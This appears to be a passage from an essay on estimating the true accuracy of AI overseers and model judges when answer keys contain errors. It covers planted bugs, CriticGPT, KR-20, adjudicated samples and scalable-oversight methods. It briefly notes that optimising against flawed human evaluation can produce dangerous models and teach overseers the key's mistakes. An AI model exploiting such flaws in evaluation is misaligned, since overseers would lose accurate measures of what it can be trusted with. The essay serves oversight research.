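Training an assistant against an answer key can teach it the key's mistakes, whereas a blood test doesn't adapt to its reference standard. If 10% of a two-option key is wrong and an overseer's true accuracy stays the same, its raw score rises by 2 points and its corrected score by 2.5 for each additional ten percentage points of the key's errors that it repeats. The problem extends beyond scoring. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) warns that strongly optimising against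 systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous models.

Training therefore makes any earlier estimate of shared errors out of date. Researchers can score the trained overseer on new questions whose answer key was not used in training or in choosing between versions. Different people should write this key, because the original writers would probably repeat some of their mistakes. Experts can also adjudicate a random sample of the overseer's verdicts after training.

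### Overseers who surpass the key's authors

Simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues showed that Staquet's correction can work even for an overseer who is better than the key, provided that the two err independently. The difficulty is finding adjudicators who can recognise the key's mistakes.

Suppose an overseer is 97% accurate, 10% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, and the overseer's errors are independent of the key's. The overseer will score 87.6% against the key. If the adjudicators recognise only half of the key's errors, they will estimate its error rate at 5%, and correcting the score with that estimate will give an accuracy of 92%. Having the same adjudicators re-check a random sample of the overseer's questions would also give about 92%, so both methods underrate the best overseers.

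This has already begun in some tasks. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in other models' work, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Researchers can avoid relying on human judgment where a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof.

Experts may also be able to answer part of a question when none can answer all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) asks each expert only whether the answer is the one option that falls within their field. Suppose that on each four-option question, an expert rules out one of the three wrong options at random. An overseer who is wrong will have chosen that option a third of the time, so one who chooses ruled-out options on 5% of questions is wrong on about 15% and right on about 85%. This estimate of accuracy is sensitive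 to expert error, and would fall by about 2.4 points if experts ruled out the right answer on 1% of questions.

### Planting errors

Oversight researchers can insert an error into an answer and know exactly what is wrong, whereas medical researchers can't give patients a disease to see whether a test detects it. In the CriticGPT study, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one in writing. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

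Researchers can also test the people who write the key on planted errors, which measures the key's sensitivity. Planted errors don't measure the key's specificity, which Staquet's formula for the overseer's sensitivity requires. Researchers don't need the formula here, because the share of planted errors that the overseer catches already estimates the overseer's sensitivity.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure. The best system made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't match a planted error were correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure how many a checker found, and also had people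 verify 316 mistakes the checker had reported in 60 published papers.

Planted errors may also be harder or easier to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than bugs that reviewers had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. This is partly a selection effect, because someone had caught every bug in the second group. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports the opposite for a system that answers questions from databases. Checks that used a model judge withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, while the system's combined score withheld 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for individual checks and the second is for the combined score.

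The way researchers choose planted errors can distort comparisons between overseers. The contractors were told to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Suppose a critic catches half of all bugs 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, an average of 70%. It would catch only 52% of the bugs that pass this filter. The catch rate of a critic with different weaknesses would fall less, so the filter favours critics that weren't used for filtering.

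Some researchers check whether their planted errors look natural. *BuggyMLE* (2026) used automated scoring to rate the realism of 222 bugs planted in machine-learning code, on a scale where 1 meant obvious sabotage, and 93% scored at least 2. A practitioner who rated 30 of the bugs without seeing the automated scores agreed with the automated category in 90% of cases. This supports the ratings, but a planted bug that looks realistic may still be easier to find than a natural one.

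### A borrowed statistic that misled

Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind exams, offers measures that need no answer key, which makes them attractive for assessing AI judges. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently an exam's items distinguish between test-takers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (September 2026) investigated what happens when researchers treat KR-20 as a measure of a judge's reliability.

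Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored 0.523 too, so the judge's modest KR-20 is not evidence that it was unreliable.

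KR-20 depended mostly on how widely the answers varied in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing that variation moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The real judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 close to that of the correct verdicts, but this was partly luck. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors came in clusters, which raised it again. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. It showed that the judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained.

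Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on error-free verdicts, to see what a perfect judge would score. Oversight researchers can similarly test a correction before relying on it. They can simulate overseers of known accuracy who share the key's errors to different degrees, apply the correction, and measure how far the result is from their known accuracy.

### Choosing an analysis

As of December 2026, no oversight experiment appears to have used a diagnostic-test correction to adjust its scores for errors in the answer key. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, used one such correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to adjust for the errors of a model that judged whether two review comments were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that these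 rates are constant as a limitation.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) came close to the design an oversight experiment needs. It compared two model judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, on 990 items. People who could not see the original labels re-examined every item that either judge had got wrong by those labels, along with a sample that both had got right. Using the new human labels shifted the comparison towards GPT-6 Astra by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another. The re-check covered every item on which one judge was right and the other wrong, so this comparison is sound if the new labels are correct. The study also recalculated each judge's accuracy, but it presents the result as a sensitivity analysis because it changed labels only on the re-examined items.

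The strongest argument against using the medical corrections here is that their likely errors mostly favor the overseer. Shared sources, shared difficulty and training against the answer key all lead overseers to repeat the key's mistakes, so a correction that assumes independent errors overstates their accuracy. That is dangerous if the result will help decide whether people can supervise a powerful system.

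An adjudicated random sample is therefore the best general choice. It works even if errors are shared or error rates vary, but it needs questions with definite answers and adjudicators who can recognise the key's mistakes. Researchers can get a slightly more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling each level of the overseer's stated confidence in proportion to the number of answers at that level. When Choi and colleagues did this with 200 of GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each level raised the error to 4.6 points.

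Researchers who have only a key can still rule out some possible scores. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a way to find every set of scores logically consistent with a group of judges' answers, including sets in which the judges' errors are correlated. Researchers could treat the key as one of the judges.

| What researchers have | Analysis it supports | What must hold |
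|---|---|---|
| Key only | Agreement with the key, plus bounds or a grid of assumed values for *e* and *s* | A defensible upper limit on *e* |
| Known error rates for the key | Staquet's formulas or the simpler correction for accuracy; bounds if errors may be shared | The rates apply to these questions, and the overseer's errors are nearly independent of the key's |
| A third independent rater | A latent class model of all three raters | No two raters share sources or an assistant |
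| An adjudicated random sample | A direct estimate of true accuracy, *e* and *s* | The adjudicators can recognise the key's mistakes and don't know who gave which answer |
| Planted errors | The sensitivity of the overseer, and of the key's authors, to those errors | Planted errors are about as hard to catch as natural ones; false alarms need a separate check |
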